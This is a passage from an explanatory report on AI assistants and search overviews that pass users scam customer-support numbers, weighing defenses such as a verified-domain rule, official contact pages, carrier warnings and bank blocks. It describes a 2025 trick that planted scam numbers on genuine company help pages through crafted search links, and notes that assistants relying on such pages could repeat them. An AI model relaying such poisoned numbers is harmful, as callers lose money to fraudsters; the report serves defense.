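The rule would also remove many useful answers. If the assistants tested by Seer Interactive had dropped the 36% of numbers missing from the companies' service pages, the share of answers with a number would have fallen from 91% to about 58%. If one number in 1,000 belonged to a scammer, the assistants would have withheld about 360 numbers to stop that one, and many of the 360 probably reached the right company. The assistants could often have given a number from the company's page instead, but only if the company publishes one.

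Some companies, such as Swiggy, have no phone line. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes a customer of Swiggy's grocery service, Instamart, who reached a fake support agent. The agent asked the customer to share their screen and accept a request for money. Under the rule, an assistant would correctly give no number. But if it only reports that it couldn't find one, the customer may keep looking until they find a scammer's number. To prevent this, the assistant needs a page where Instamart says it has no phone line.

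Without such a page, a model may send the customer somewhere else. Koebler (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Keeps Telling People 404 Media Can Solve Their Tech Support Problems* that his news site was receiving many AI-written emails begging for help, which he blamed on the lack of customer service at big technology companies. Emailing a journalist is safer than calling a scam call center, but it doesn't get anyone's account back.

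Regional numbers are a milder problem. IHG's numbers for different countries would all pass the check, but the assistant would still have to ask where the caller is or show the whole list.

A scammer's number can also pass the rule. If a scammer plants a PDF with a fake admissions office number on a university's own site, the number passes because it appears on the verified domain. Accepting only numbers from one designated contact page would prevent this, unless a hacker changed that page.

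### Fake numbers on genuine websites

In June 2025, scammers got their phone numbers to appear on the real websites of Apple, Microsoft and Netflix without hacking them. Malwarebytes' *Scammers hijack websites of Bank of America, Netflix, Microsoft, and more* (2025) found the same trick on the sites of Bank of America, Facebook, HP and PayPal.

The scam started with a Google ad for customer support, which linked to the company's genuine help pages with a search already filled in. In place of a search term, the scammer had written something like "call now" and a phone number. Many websites repeat a visitor's search at the top of the results, so Netflix's own page displayed the scammer's text. The address bar showed the real Netflix address because the visitor was on Netflix's site. SecurityWeek's *Apple, Netflix, Microsoft Sites 'Hacked' for Tech Support Scams* called the method unsophisticated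 but efficient.

HP's page gave some warning because the words "4 Results for" appeared before the message. Malwarebytes found Apple's page the hardest to recognize as false. It appeared to tell visitors that their search had no matches and that they should call the number instead.

An assistant that accepted any page on a verified domain could have accepted these numbers too. Malwarebytes described people who arrived through ads, so it's unclear whether an assistant ever retrieved one of the links. Opening the designated contact page directly would avoid the problem, because the scammer's text exists only in the crafted link. The companies could also stop their search pages from displaying text taken from a link. Malwarebytes recommended its free browser extension, which it said had caught the Netflix example, but one example from the vendor doesn't show how often the extension catches these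 scams.

### Companies that scammers impersonate

An airline can put its phone numbers on one plain page that needs no login, list them by country and keep them current. The page costs little, but answering the extra calls costs much more.

Seer recommends that brands start with their customer service pages. Seer didn't compare answers before and after a company improved its page, so its data can't show that this works. The advice is still sensible, because the verified domain rule depends on such a page and customers need one to check a number.

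Companies can also monitor what assistants tell their customers. Because a fake number may appear only occasionally, a bank would have to ask each assistant the same question dozens of times. A bank that finds a fake number still has to persuade someone else to remove it. Much of the case for monitoring comes from companies with something to sell, including Seer, Podqi, Aurascape and Vigilance. None of them has published a trial showing that customers of monitored brands lose less money.

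### Phone carriers and payment companies

Cutting off a scam number disables every page that contains it. A single disconnection would have made all of Woodard's airline pages useless.

Carriers would need to change how they screen calls, because the spam warnings on many phones cover incoming calls and these customers place the call themselves. A carrier could play a warning before connecting a call to a reported number. If the report turned out to be wrong, a warning would do less damage than disconnecting the number. Reports could easily be wrong, since an honest but expensive travel agency may draw the same complaints as a scammer. The bigger weakness is that a call center can get a new number, and the old one may belong to a carrier in another country. No carrier appears to have published results from using warnings or disconnection against fake support lines.

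Banks and card companies can block a charge without knowing where the caller found the number, as American Express did with Marcia Hannon's. This defense works less well when a travel agency with a legitimate card account charges three times the normal price for a valid ticket. It also blocks some payments by honest customers.

The losses are large enough to justify some inconvenience. Tech and customer support scams cost people $2.1 billion in 2025, according to complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Only investment fraud and business email compromise cost more. The $2.1 billion covers all support scams, however the scammer and victim made contact. The planned EU refund rules would give banks there another reason to check suspicious payments more carefully.

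### Advice to callers

The Israeli researchers advise people to check support numbers and payment pages on the company's official site, NEWSru.co.il reported. Tom's Guide's *I almost got scammed by AI Overviews* tells readers never to call a number straight from an AI Overview. Banks and credit unions have started giving customers similar warnings.

Before the AI problem arose, the FBI warned in *Cyber Criminals Impersonating Brands Using Search Engine Advertisement Services to Defraud Users* about ads that lead to copies of real companies' websites. Its "take a beat" campaign urges people to slow down when a message demands immediate action. iDrop News' *FBI Says 'Take a Beat'* added that readers should compare any number with the one on the back of their card or on their bank's website.

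The 2025 attack shows that someone who reaches a company's official site through an ad can still see a fake number, although Tom's Guide wrote that using the number on the official site "guarantees" verified information. In July 2026 the FBI gave more precise instructions for its own complaint site, which scammers had copied. According to Help Net Security's *Fake FBI agents target people who already got scammed* (2026), the FBI told people to type the address into the browser, skip sponsored results and check that the domain ends in .gov. Typing the address would also have defeated the Netflix trick, because the fake number was in the link. Checking the domain ending doesn't work for airlines, since anyone can register a .com address.

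The number printed on a bank card is probably the best one to use for calling the bank, because the customer doesn't have to search for it. Malwarebytes suggests checking a number against earlier messages from the company, and hanging up if the agent asks for personal or banking details unrelated to the call. The second test has limits, because a fake airline agent can plausibly ask for a card number to change a ticket.

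All of this depends on the customer being able to find a working official number. Neither Alex Rivlin nor Marcia Hannon had managed to find one before turning to Google.
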